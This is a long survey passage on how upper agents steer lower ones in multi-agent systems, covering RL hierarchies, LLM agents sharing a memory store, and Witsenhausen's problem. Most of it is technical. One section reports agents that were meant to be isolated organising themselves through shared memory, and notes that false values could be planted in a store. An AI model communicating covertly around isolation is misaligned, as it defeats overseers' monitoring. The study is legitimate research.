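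In *Reinforcement Networks*, Kryzhanovskiy, Glazyrina and colleagues (2025) generalise TAG and call its downward actions "instructions". They define an agent's observation as a pair, the messages from below and the instructions from above, and write the policy as π(a | o). This definition makes the instruction part of the observation without changing anything about the system.

The reward used to train a lower agent does make a difference, as a small example with invented numbers shows. The agent can choose A or B, and it receives a signal from above that is also A or B. The environment always gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. An engineer can train the agent on that reward or on a different one for matching the signal.

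| Signal | Action | Reward for obeying | Reward from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for obeying learns to match the signal, while one rewarded by the environment learns to ignore the signal and choose A every time. Both agents have the same inputs and could have learned the same policies, so the wiring can't explain the difference.

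FeUdal Networks combine the environment's reward with a reward for obeying. Suppose the environment gives 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, and the agent receives an additional α for obeying. After signal B, it receives 1 for choosing A and α for choosing B, so it will obey only if α is greater than 1. In TAG, α is zero, so the agent receives only the environment's reward.

An agent can still have a reason to follow the signal when α is zero, if the upper agent knows something it doesn't. Suppose that A is the paying action 80% of the time and B the other 20%, and only the upper agent can see which it is. If the signal is right with probability q, then after signal B the probability that B pays is

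0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8(1 − q))

This is more than half only if q is above 0.8. If the upper agent is right 70% of the time, choosing B is rewarded only about 37% of the time when the signal is B, so the lower agent does better by continuing to choose A. An agent rewarded for obeying would follow the signal however often it was wrong. Without that reward, the signal is more like advice, and its influence depends on how reliable it has been.

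If the signal is always right, both agents will learn to match it, and nobody could tell their finished policies apart. For agents that have stopped learning, the reward is then a fact about their training and not their architecture. But if they keep learning and the signal becomes unreliable, only the agent without a reward for obeying will stop following it. An engineer who plans to retrain the system therefore needs to know which reward it uses.

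A high score doesn't prove that the upper agent is in control either. Ahilan and Dayan discuss a game in which two players choose A or B, and both score 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Suppose one player is a manager and sends the other, a worker, a signal before they choose. If the worker earns the shared score, it could learn to choose B whatever the signal is, and the manager could learn to choose A. They would score 1 every time, even though the signal had no effect on the worker's choice.

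In Ahilan and Dayan's version, the signal determines which action earns the worker its reward. If the manager sends A, the worker's best choice is A whatever the manager does, so the manager chooses B. If the manager sends B, the worker chooses B and the manager chooses A. The score is the same as before, but the manager can now decide which of the two outcomes happens.

### Whether lower agents learn to ignore the signal

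This problem occurs in practice. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a task with two agents, a speaker and a listener. Only the speaker can see which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and only the listener can move. Both receive more reward the closer the listener gets to the target. With several standard algorithms that trained each agent separately, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. With one of them, the speaker always sent the same message.

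The paper suggests this happens because the agents don't get a consistent learning signal. If the speaker sends the right message while the listener is still moving in the wrong direction, the speaker gets a penalty. The speaker then has little reason to send informative messages, and the listener has little reason to attend to them.

Agents with a shared reward can overcome this. When a critic received every agent's observations and actions during training, the listener reached the target 84% of the time. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) found that correcting old messages in the stored training data also helped listeners reach their targets more often.

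Ahilan and Dayan instead rewarded listeners for obedience. They made the speaker a manager and rewarded each listener for approaching whichever landmark the speaker assigned, even if it was the wrong one. Only the manager's reward depended on the listener's distance from the true target. The table gives each method's average reward per episode, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Reward for obeying | Shared reward, central critic | Shared reward, separate training | Always going to the middle |
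|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.6 | −6.6 | −14.3 | −17.3 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.8 | −16.0 | −19.3 | −19.6 |
| 10 | 6 | −9.0 | −19.8 | −21.2 | −19.0 |

With 12 landmarks, listeners that shared the reward and trained separately did barely better than a listener that always goes to the middle. Rewarding obedience worked much better, but Ahilan and Dayan also trained the workers before the manager and made the manager repeat each message for eight steps. Without the repetition, their method did about as well as the central-critic method. Repetition made no difference to the central-critic method, so the benefit seems to come from combining repetition with a reward for obeying.

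Other methods also stop a lower agent from ignoring the signal. Dayan and Hinton describe a system by Jameson in which both levels earned the same reward, but training also pushed the lower agent's predictions of future reward to depend on the upper agent's output. The system learned to balance a pole. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their worker to calculate its choices by multiplying by the manager's goal, with no constant term that could take the goal's place. These methods make the lower agent respond to the signal, but not necessarily follow it. A worker that multiplies by the goal, for example, could still learn to do the opposite of what the goal specifies.

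TAG's bottom agents receive a reward for the task but not for obeying the level above, so they could plausibly learn to ignore it. In Simple Spread they can also see the landmarks, unlike the listener. But they still have to agree on which agent goes to which landmark, and a signal could help with that even if it contained no new information about the landmarks.

Paolo and colleagues looked for evidence that the bottom agents in their two-level systems use the signal. For each action a bottom agent took in an episode, they recorded the signal it had most often received when taking that action. These pairings stayed the same over many episodes. When they instead paired one agent's signals with another agent's actions, the pairings changed from episode to episode.

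This makes it unlikely that the bottom agents had simply learned to ignore the signal, but it doesn't rule it out. The top agent sees everything the bottom agents see, so it might have learned to send signals that match what each agent was about to do anyway, like the manager and worker who both go home at five because they see the same clock. A better test would be to scramble the signals in a trained system and check whether the bottom agents behave differently, but Paolo and colleagues don't report doing this. They did find that the action paired with a given signal could change during training, since no reward fixed the signal's meaning.

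Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their framework allows any loop-free network of agents, so a lower agent can have several superiors and a signal can skip a level. They compared 3PPO with independent PPO and with a version of 3PPO that had extra links from the top agent to the bottom ones. On Simple Spread, every hierarchy beat independent PPO, and the version with extra links learned fastest.

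In the Balance task, the agents hold up a line with a package resting on it and carry the package to a goal. Independent PPO finished with a higher score than 3PPO, but 3PPO with the extra links matched that score with about two-thirds as much training as independent PPO. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues suggest that too much hierarchy may restrict the small corrections the task requires.

The bottom agents in 3PPO scored lower than agents that never received a signal, which suggests that the signal made them worse. If they had learned to ignore an unhelpful signal, they should have scored about the same. But 3PPO also had a learning rate four times as high as independent PPO, among other differences in training, so the signal may not be the cause.

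### TAG and the four marks

TAG has only one of the four marks that distinguish a case from a command.

In 2PPO on Simple Spread, the sizes of the agents' inputs show that the top agent has a reserved channel to the four bottom agents. The top agent receives 96 numbers, 24 for each bottom agent. Each bottom agent receives its own 24 numbers plus one for the signal from above. The top agent chooses one of five signals for each bottom agent, which gives it 625 possible actions (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). It can therefore address a different signal to each bottom agent.

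The channel has no dynamics of its own, because a signal stays the same until the upper agent replaces it, and no other agent writes to the channel. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues' extra links give a bottom agent two superiors, but each superior's signal still arrives as a separate input.

TAG has only the last mark, because its lower agents get no reward for obeying. They resemble the cat that someone shouts at, although a cat may learn that it is worth responding to some shouts.

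TAG therefore isn't a good example of environment-mediated control, since the extra input would count as a shared environment only if a mailbox did. But it isn't clearly direct command either, because the signal sets the lower agent's goal or action only if that agent has learned to treat it as an instruction. The predictions that an upper traffic controller sends to a lower one are similar.

An upper agent could alter a lower agent's observations in a stronger sense by overwriting some of the 24 numbers the lower agent already receives. If it changed a landmark's apparent position, a lower agent that always heads for the nearest landmark might go somewhere else without having to learn what any signal means. The upper agent could also move the landmark itself, which would be much closer to locking the corridor because it would change what all four agents see and where they have to go.

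*Scalable, Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods Inspired by Stigmergy and Ant Colonies* (Nguyen, 2021) combined learning with a real shared medium. Simulated cars learned to push boxes into holes, which created paths that other cars could use. Hand-written rules then coordinated the cars through pheromones, which here are numbers that affect what a car chooses to do. A car can drive across a filled hole without receiving any message about who filled it. This is stigmergy rather than control, because no upper agent decides which paths the others should take. The method had some success, but policies that worked in their training environments behaved unpredictably once Nguyen put many cars together.

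## Language-model agents that share a store

The lower agents in TAG had to learn what a signal meant, but a language model can understand a note the first time it reads one. A shared file or database can therefore connect two language-model agents without any training for the purpose. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens even when the agents haven't been told that other agents exist.

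### Two halves of a calculation

The researchers, at Tampere University in Finland, gave four copies of the same model a short arithmetic task each. Two of the tasks were self-contained. The other two were halves of one calculation. One agent had to add up the digits of its number to get C_A, another had to do the same with a different number to get C_B, and both had to report C_A × C_B. Neither agent saw the other's number. (In a second version the halves were remainders, and the answer was their sum.)

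Each agent had at most 20 steps. At each step it could list the names of the entries in a store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as attached to the agent's workspace "so that long assignments do not have to recompute intermediate work", and included the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". It didn't mention other agents, and the entries didn't show who had written them.

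In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and agent 2 had 659838, whose digits add up to 39. The run took just under three minutes.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 | Agents 1 and 3 (self-contained tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store, which is empty | Does the same | Do the same |
| 1 | Writes C_B = 34 | Writes C_A = 39 | Write 52 and then 77 under the same name |
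| 2 | Lists the store and sees C_A | Lists the store and sees C_B | Both read the entry and get 77 |
| 3 | Reads C_A and gets 39 | Reads C_B and gets 34 | Submit 52 and 77 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again | |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 | |

Agent 0 gave this reason for writing: "C_A has not been supplied, so I will save the known intermediate result". It then found an entry with exactly the name it needed. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a different sequence, but they chose the same name for their results, so agent 3 overwrote agent 1's 52 with 77. Agent 1 noticed that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. It could check the value against its own task, but agent 0 had no way to check 39.

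Abrahamsson and colleagues ran nine models. The table gives the results from their original laboratory, excluding runs in which either agent in the pair hit an error or sent unusable replies.

| Model | Runs | A paired agent wrote to the store | Some agent read another's entry | Both paired agents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
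| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to write. Claude Haiku always did, while the higher-tier Claude Sonnet rarely did. Nearly all the models read entries, and agents did so in 493 of the 501 runs in which a listing had shown them someone else's entry.

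Those 501 runs include a replication by a second researcher in the group, who rebuilt the environment from a written protocol without access to the original system. With the original prompts, most models behaved much as before, but GPT-5.4 mini read other agents' entries in only 7 of 28 runs. The replication lost 49 of its 50 GPT-5.4 runs because the software rejected replies that contained several actions. The model often gave such replies through the online service used for the replication, which was different from the original one.

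### Making the store private

In a follow-up experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a store that only it could see, with the same prompts and four operations. When GPT-6 Astra's agents shared a store, both paired agents were correct in 49 of 50 runs in the original implementation and 47 of 50 in the replication. With private stores, both were correct in 0 of 50 runs in either implementation. The agents still saved their results in every run, then kept listing and reading their own stores, where the other agent's half never arrived.

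The private store held the medium fixed, because nothing one agent wrote could change what another read. It shows that the two halves were connected only through the store. An earlier control removed the store altogether, but that also changed what the agents could do.

In a reverse test, the researchers put both halves in a shared store before the agents started. All four models found the values and used them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in 100 runs of the original study, succeeded in 50 of 50 runs in both implementations. So a model that leaves no traces may still respond to them, and its failure to write does not protect against others who can write to the store.

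An upper agent with access to the store could probably exploit this by writing a value that the lower agents need but can't check. The researchers supplied only correct values, so they didn't test how the models would treat a false one.

### An instruction to look again

The researchers then kept the store shared but removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting". In both implementations, the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

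Every paired agent listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and its partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the original implementation and 97 of 100 in the replication listed the store again after their partner had written. Without the instruction, none did. Some had already submitted an answer, and others were still working but never looked again. A paired agent also wrote something in 28 of 50 runs in the original implementation and 23 of 50 in the replication, compared with all 50 in each when the instruction was present.

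The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4 mini, whose agents read one another's entries in 33 of 50 runs with the instruction and 11 of 50 without it. The replication found no clear difference for that model, but it lost many runs to rejected replies. Claude Sonnet 5 agents hardly ever read one another's entries, with or without the instruction.

The instruction is a direct command from the experimenters to each agent and doesn't mention any other agent, yet it affected whether one agent's trace reached another. In Paredes García's terms, it changed the agents' response rules without changing the medium, as activating YAP did in cells on a gel. An upper agent that works through a shared store therefore has to know when the lower agents check the store, as well as how they respond to what they find there.

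### What counts as coordination

Abrahamsson and colleagues use "coordination" to mean a cross-agent read, in which an agent reads an entry whose current value another agent wrote. They point out that this is weaker than the word suggests. For example, agent 1's read of 77 counts even though agent 1 discarded the value.

Some cross-agent reads are accidental. When the second researcher ran the experiment with newly written prompts, GPT-5 nano produced such reads in 17 of 50 runs without ever listing the store's contents. In most cases, an agent had saved a note under a name such as "calc" or "temp", another agent had overwritten it, and the first agent read back the wrong value. If we exclude reads of entries that the reader had written to earlier, only 2 of the 17 runs still contain a cross-agent read. The paired agents were not both correct in any of the 50 runs.

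Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish the claims that an agent accesses another's output, that the output changes what the agent does, and that the other agent wrote it to be read. The step records show the access directly. The correct answers disappeared when the store was private, which shows the influence, but nothing shows that agents wrote their outputs to be read.

They treat the similar rates of writing to shared and private stores as evidence against intent. This evidence is fairly weak because the agents couldn't tell the two conditions apart, so an agent that hoped for readers would have written in both. The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative, at least about the readers. Of 381 paired agents that read another's entry in the original laboratory, 21 mentioned some other worker, agent or process, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 100 did. The readers were apparently looking up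 a variable that the task had named.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another organised themselves through shared infrastructure. Lütje (2026) notes in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* that, according to OpenAI's report, unauthorised communication "usually" came from agents' use of external memory. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any store that agents share as a communication channel, including by logging who wrote each entry.

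The Tampere experiment has no upper agent. The four agents are copies of one model with the same access to the store, and none has a target for what another should do. The setting was also favourable, because the tasks were short and their wording included the names the agents needed. In the original laboratory, 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads used a name from the task text.

### Shared media against messages and managers

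Other researchers build shared media on purpose. The oldest such design in AI is the blackboard, on which several specialised programs post partial solutions to a problem. Lütje points out that a classical blackboard system has a component that decides which program acts next, whereas a stigmergic medium has none. This component ranks above the programs, but it steers them by choosing which one acts, not by changing what is on the board.

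Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, dispenses with such a component. The medium is a week's schedule of meetings, divided into 20 two-hour blocks. Software gives each block a "pressure", which measures how bad it is:

pressure = gaps + 2 × double bookings + 0.5 × unevenness of room use

Here "gaps" is the share of empty slots. A block with a fifth of its slots empty, one double booking and an unevenness of 0.1 has a pressure of 0.2 + 2 + 0.05 = 2.25.

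In each round, language models propose changes to the blocks whose pressure is above a threshold. For each proposal, the model is given only the block it would change. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the schedule and applies the best ones that lower the pressure. It also keeps a score of how settled each block is. The score rises after a successful change and decays over time, so the agents eventually reconsider blocks that seemed finished.

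Rodriguez proves that this process settles under certain conditions. Suppose each change lowers the pressure of its own block by at least δ and raises that of each of the other n − 1 blocks by at most ε. Then the total falls by at least δ − (n − 1)ε with every change. Starting from a total of P, the number of changes can't exceed

P / (δ − (n − 1)ε)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. The proof limits how many improvements are possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will find one. This matters in practice, because most of the medium and hard problems remained unsolved after 50 rounds.

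Rodriguez compared the method with a group of agents that talk to one another and with a "hierarchical" system. All three used the same small models and had 270 trials each.

| Method | Easy problems solved | Medium | Hard | All | Tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% | 617,000 |
| Conversation | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% | 161,000 |
| Hierarchical | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 38,000 |

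These figures provide little evidence about managers, because the hierarchical system is a single agent with no manager in the usual sense. The agent always works on the worst block and tries one change at a time. If the software rejects the change, that block is still the worst, so the agent goes back to it. In two-thirds of the trials, the agent never made a successful change. A manager that could give up on a difficult block and assign a different one might have done much better.

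The comparison with conversation is fairer, though the pressure field used almost four times as many tokens. Token use per problem solved was similar, at 1.27 million for the pressure field and 1.45 million for conversation.

Coordination between agents also seems unlikely to explain the pressure field's success. On easy problems, one agent solved 25 of 30, two solved 28 and four solved 25. Since one agent did as well as four, the benefit probably comes from measuring the schedule and testing each change before applying it. The evidence that decay helps is weak too. The full system solved 29 of 30 easy problems and the version without decay solved 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

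The pressure field contains a feedback loop that controls the state of the schedule. The designer chose the pressure formula and the threshold in advance, and no agent adjusts them to change what the other agents do. The software that rejects bad changes resembles the reaction function in the Game of Life experiment, because it determines which attempts succeed. That experiment also has a controller that varies the rule, which the pressure field lacks.

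*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of traces that expire. Its agents have no names, roles or manager. Each sees its own information and the traces on its links to a few neighbours. A trace records how new a claim is, how much support and conflict it has met, and how long remains before it expires. All the agents use the same learned rule to choose an action, leave or pass on traces, and commit to a claim or withdraw from it. On a test in which each agent holds one piece of the information needed for an answer, groups of 64 agents succeeded 58.2% of the time. Methods with fixed rules, or with exchanges that leave no lasting trace, reached about 15%.

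This comparison is some evidence that lasting traces help, but it doesn't isolate the medium's contribution, because Zou and colleagues' method combines the traces with a specially trained response rule. The traces also travel over links between particular neighbours, which makes them more like messages than entries in a common store. There is no upper agent either. The designers influence the group by training the response rule, not by altering the medium while the agents work.

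### When one agent writes the outline

In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), one agent shapes the medium for the rest. The medium is a shared code document and a table of unfinished pieces. It uses conflict-free replicated data types, which let several agents edit their own copies at once and guarantee that all copies end up the same. An "outliner" agent first writes a skeleton of the program, with a marker wherever code is missing. Up to five other agents then fill in the pieces, and an evaluator scores the result.

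To claim a piece, an agent writes its name beside it in the table, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents have claimed the same piece, a fixed rule decides which name stays, and the other agent moves on. Pugachev proves that at most one agent can win each piece, provided that the copies have become identical by the time the agents check. But Pugachev gives 50 milliseconds as the median time for an update to spread, with one in twenty taking 200 milliseconds or longer, so the copies may sometimes still differ at that point, and two agents could each see their own name.

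Pugachev compared agents working in parallel with the same process run in sequence, so the results are not evidence about coordination through messages or managers. Pugachev ran each of six programming tasks 50 times in each mode. Working in parallel was 13.1% slower on average. It was 21.1% faster on a tic-tac-toe game and 39.4% slower on a program that animates algorithms.

The three tasks that slowed down were also those in which the parallel agents wrote far more code (82% to 189% more). Per character of code, parallel work was faster on five of the six tasks. Pugachev concludes that the slowdown comes from the extra code, not from coordination overhead. But if agents write more code because they can't see what the others are about to write, the extra code is itself overhead from coordinating this way. A language model that graded the programs rated the parallel versions 25% higher for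 performance and 7.7% lower for code quality.

Agents with identical copies can still produce pieces that don't fit together, because two agents can declare the same variable or expect different types of data. Pugachev estimates the rate of such conflicts at 5–10% from an inspection of 60 runs, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear.

The outliner is only partly an upper agent. It affects the others only by changing a document they share, and it doesn't know which agent will take which piece. But it writes the skeleton once and then stops, so it only influences them. It would be controlling them if it watched the code take shape and rewrote the remaining markers whenever the program drifted from the plan. The markers are also close to commands, like the task list that Claude Code's teams share, because the other agents have instructions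 to look for them and fill them in.

### Variables that an orchestrator writes

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes a design with a more active upper agent, modelled on morphogens such as Bicoid in the fly embryo. An orchestrator tracks a few variables, such as the difficulty of the current task, the group's confidence in its solution and the share of the budget remaining. After every step it updates them and inserts them into each agent's prompt, followed by the words "Adjust your strategy accordingly". Agents should reason in detail when they read "high complexity" and use quick rules of thumb when they read "low complexity". More agents join the task when confidence is low. Banu presents this as a design pattern and gives no success rates for it to compare with those of messaging or an ordinary manager.

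The orchestrator outranks the agents and writes something that all of them read. However, this version lacks all four marks. The variables have a reserved place in the prompt, they stay the same until the orchestrator changes them, nobody else writes them, and the agents are language models trained to follow instructions. "Adjust your strategy accordingly" is an instruction, although it leaves the choice of strategy to the agent.

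It also isn't clear that the orchestrator is steering. If it reports that 30% of the budget remains because 30% does remain, it is giving the agents information, much as an upper traffic controller might send a forecast. But if the agents' answers became careless and the orchestrator raised the stated complexity until the answers improved, it would be controlling the agents' effort by changing what it told them about the task.

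Banu's second version is further from command. Each agent has its own level of a variable, and the levels spread through the network of agents and decay:

new level = (1 − γ) × [(1 − d) × own level + d × share from neighbours]

Here d is the fraction that an agent passes on at each step, split equally among its neighbours, and γ is the fraction that decays. An agent that acts as a source adds a fixed amount to its own level before the levels spread. The signal now has its own dynamics, and several sources can add to it.

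To steer agents this way, an upper agent would have to know how the whole network was connected, not only how far each agent was from the source. In an example with invented numbers, three agents are in a row, with d = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, and the first agent adds 1 at every step. Their levels settle at about 2.7, 4.5 and 1.8. Banu expects agents near a source to have high levels and distant ones to have low levels, but here the middle agent ends up well above the source because both its neighbours pass everything they give away to it, while it splits its own share between them.

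The same design includes a "watcher" that comes closer to being a controller. It monitors each stage of the work. When a reading crosses a set threshold, the watcher writes "retry", "escalate" or "halt" into a store that the stages share, and the program that runs the stages reads the entry and carries it out. Although the entry sits in shared memory next to the agents' notes, it is a direct command because it specifies what one particular reader must do.

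## Whether environment-mediated control reduces to sending messages

Banu's watcher writes its commands into a store that other programs read, so some changes to a shared environment are also messages. A sceptic can argue that all such changes are messages. Environment-mediated control would then be an indirect way of sending messages, and whatever engineers know about message-passing systems would apply to it.

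### Translating in both directions

One translation counts the message channel as part of the environment. The state of the medium is then a pair (w, c), where w is the state of the building and c is the contents of the worker's mailbox. Sending a command is an action that changes c. The worker's action is R(O(w, c)), which has the same form as a response to a locked door. Paredes García proves that media combined in this way still form a system of the same kind, as long as every observation and update remains defined for the combined state. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues rewrote TAG's policy in much the same way. Under this translation, even the outer controller of a cascade counts as leaving a trace in a medium, in this case a wire.

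The other translation turns the medium into an agent whose memory holds the state m. Whenever another agent acts, it sends this new agent a message describing the action. The new agent applies the update rule and any decay, then sends each of the others what they would have observed. In the corridor example, the manager sends the building the message "lock the right-hand door". The worker sends "open the right-hand door", gets the reply "it won't open", and turns left as before.

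In this version, the manager commands the building. The building's reply to the worker is a message, not a command, because it doesn't set the worker's goal, target value or action. The same translation makes a thermometer reading a message from the room. So the argument may reduce environment-mediated control to sending messages, but this is a weaker result than reducing it to direct command. To turn the reply into a command, the sceptic would have to give the worker a different response rule, which would change the system rather than redescribe it. In the cascade, for example, calling the oil pressure a message doesn't make it act as a new set point.

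The translation into messages also works only if the building, or any other relay, has the same restrictions as the medium it replaces. In the example of a hundred agents and one signal, the relay would have to send every agent the same number. Otherwise, the upper agent could choose which 80 of them act.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses separate symbols for messages from humans and other agents and for measurements of the physical system. It allows for ambiguity only in the messages, and sets that ambiguity to zero in its analysis. But the controller receives both as parts of one "information state", so the separate symbols don't show that the two kinds of input work differently.

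### Simulating a shared memory

Distributed computing has an exact version of the second translation. Machines in a shared-memory system read and write one store, while those in a message-passing system can only send messages to each other. *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems* (Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev, 1995) shows how message-passing machines can simulate a shared memory, even if some of them crash and messages take arbitrarily long, provided that a majority keep working.

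Each machine keeps its own copy of the stored value, along with a version number. For a memory with one writer and several readers, the method works like this:

1. The writer gives the new value the next version number and sends both to every machine.
2. A machine replaces its copy if the incoming number is higher than its own, and confirms.
3. The writer treats the write as finished once a majority have confirmed.
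4. A reader asks every machine for its copy, waits for a majority to reply, and picks the value with the highest version number.
5. Before using that value, the reader sends it to every machine and again waits for a majority to confirm.

The method works because any two majorities have at least one machine in common. With five machines, a majority is three, and two groups of three must overlap. The reader therefore always gets a reply from at least one machine that received the latest finished write. Without the last step, one reader could get the new value while a write is still in progress, and a later reader could get the old one.

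With n machines, a write takes up to 2n messages and one round trip, and a read takes up to 4n messages and two round trips. With five machines, that is up to 10 messages for a write and up to 20 for a read. The machines also store five copies of everything.

If half or more of the machines crash, reads and writes can wait forever. No method avoids this, because the others can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. Suppose four machines split into two pairs that can't reach each other. If each pair carries on alone, a reader in one pair will miss what a writer in the other has just written. The machines must therefore either wait or risk giving an out-of-date answer.

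The opposite simulation, of messages by shared memory, is easy because the memory can hold a mailbox for each pair of machines. The sceptic therefore has a strong case for digital stores. An engineer could replace the store in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with one simulated by messages, and the language models would have the same four operations. The extra delay might still matter, because the models found an entry only if it appeared before they stopped looking.

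The simulated memory also keeps its contents unchanged until somebody writes to it, and a reader gets exactly what a writer wrote. It doesn't evaporate like a scent or block a worker like a door. A programmer can add a decay rule, but then the machines are simulating a scent from a model, and the simulation is only as accurate as that model.

Even among digital systems, a simulated memory can behave correctly by the usual standard and still change the probabilities of a program's results. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011) showed this in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*. The change can occur when a program makes random choices and whoever controls the timing of its steps can react to them.

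### When one medium can stand in for another

The machines in this method need the version numbers, although these are not part of the stored value. Paredes García's theorems address when a medium can do the same job without such details. They compare a detailed medium with one that omits something, such as the time each entry was made.

The medium without time stamps is an adequate substitute for the one with them exactly when every agent would respond to each state in the same way if the time stamps were removed. The substitute fails if even one agent treats a fresh entry differently from a stale one.

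The substitute must also change in the right way when agents act. It does so for an ordinary write, because writing an entry and then ignoring its time stamp gives the same result as writing it on a board without time stamps. Paredes García extends this to any finite sequence of writes, provided that agents make them one at a time.

An action that depends on a trace's age cannot be reproduced in an environment that doesn't record times. For example, the action "confirm the booking if somebody made it after ten o'clock" changes a board with a booking from eleven but not a board with the same booking from nine. Without times, the two boards are in the same state, so any one action must have the same result on both and cannot match the original.

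Paredes García also works out how much detail the substitute needs. Suppose a board has three notices and an agent follows whichever is newest. Without times, the three possible situations look identical, so an adequate substitute must have at least three versions of that board. The versions need to record only which notice is newest, not the times. In general, the smallest adequate substitute needs one version for each different pattern of responses that the plain board doesn't distinguish.

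These theorems show that a translation into messages has to carry everything about the medium that agents respond to, which may be more than its visible contents. They rule out a translation that leaves out how old a notice is, but not one that includes the time it was posted, so they don't refute the sceptic.

Their scope is also narrow. Paredes García covers only one pair of media, both digital stores, and leaves out actions that overlap in time. The comparison doesn't account for the resources actions use, how long they take or what happens when something fails. Two systems could therefore count as equivalent even if one needed far more resources to run. This omission matters because the best-known reply to the sceptic is about resource use.

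### Witsenhausen's problem

In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), Hans Witsenhausen described two controllers that act one after the other on a single number, the state. Both are meant to bring it to zero. The first controller observes the state exactly but is penalized for moving it. The second can move it without penalty but gets only a noisy reading. The first can't send the second a message, so it can inform the second only by moving the state they both control.

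In symbols,

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

cost = k² × (average of u₁²) + (average of x₂²)

The starting state x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ and makes the move u₁. The second sees y and makes the move u₂. The noise is also normal, with standard deviation 1, and k sets how heavily the first controller's moves are penalized.

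Researchers usually test their methods on the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate a widely varying state from a noisy reading, and the average squared error is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the first controller moves the state all the way to zero, the second has nothing left to do, but the average penalty for the moves is 0.04 × 25 = 1.

A linear rule multiplies what a controller sees by a constant. The best linear rules for the benchmark score 0.96 (lower is better), which is hardly better than doing nothing, even though linear rules are the best possible in similar problems with a single controller that remembers everything it has seen. Two linear rules tie for this score. In one, the first controller shrinks the state by about 4%, and in the other by about 96%.

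Witsenhausen found a much better rule, in which the first controller moves any positive state to +5 and any negative state to −5. The second controller then only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and noise of this size almost never causes an error. The moves are small when the state starts near ±5, and the average penalty for them is 0.404.

A linear rule shrinks the range of possible states but leaves it continuous, so a noisy reading always leaves some doubt about where the state is. The two-level rule removes that doubt, although it leaves the state far from zero. This works better because the second controller can move the state without penalty once it knows where the state is. The first controller's move is therefore partly a signal to the second.

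More levels make the moves shorter. If the first controller moves the state to the nearest multiple of 6.5, its moves add about 0.14 to the cost. The second controller now confuses neighbouring levels slightly more often, and the total cost is roughly 0.17. The best known rules refine this staircase by adjusting the levels and giving each step a slight slope. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reached 0.16692462, the lowest cost known at the time, and later searches have improved on it only slightly.

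| First controller's rule (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Move the state to zero | 1.00 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Move the state to +5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Best known staircase | about 0.167 |
| Tell the second controller x₀ over a free, exact line | 0 |

The last row isn't a solution to Witsenhausen's problem, because it adds a communication line that the problem doesn't include. With that line, the first controller could leave the state alone and the second could cancel it exactly. This is the main difficulty for the view that a shared medium is as good as a message channel. The sceptic can still model the state as a relay, but each message must then incur a penalty, pick up noise, and move the state that the second controller has to correct.

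### Why the problem is hard

Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, explain why the standard method, dynamic programming, fails. It works backwards from the last decision and requires later decisions to draw on everything known earlier, but here the second controller never learns x₀. Its readings depend on the first controller's rule, so changing that rule changes what those readings mean.

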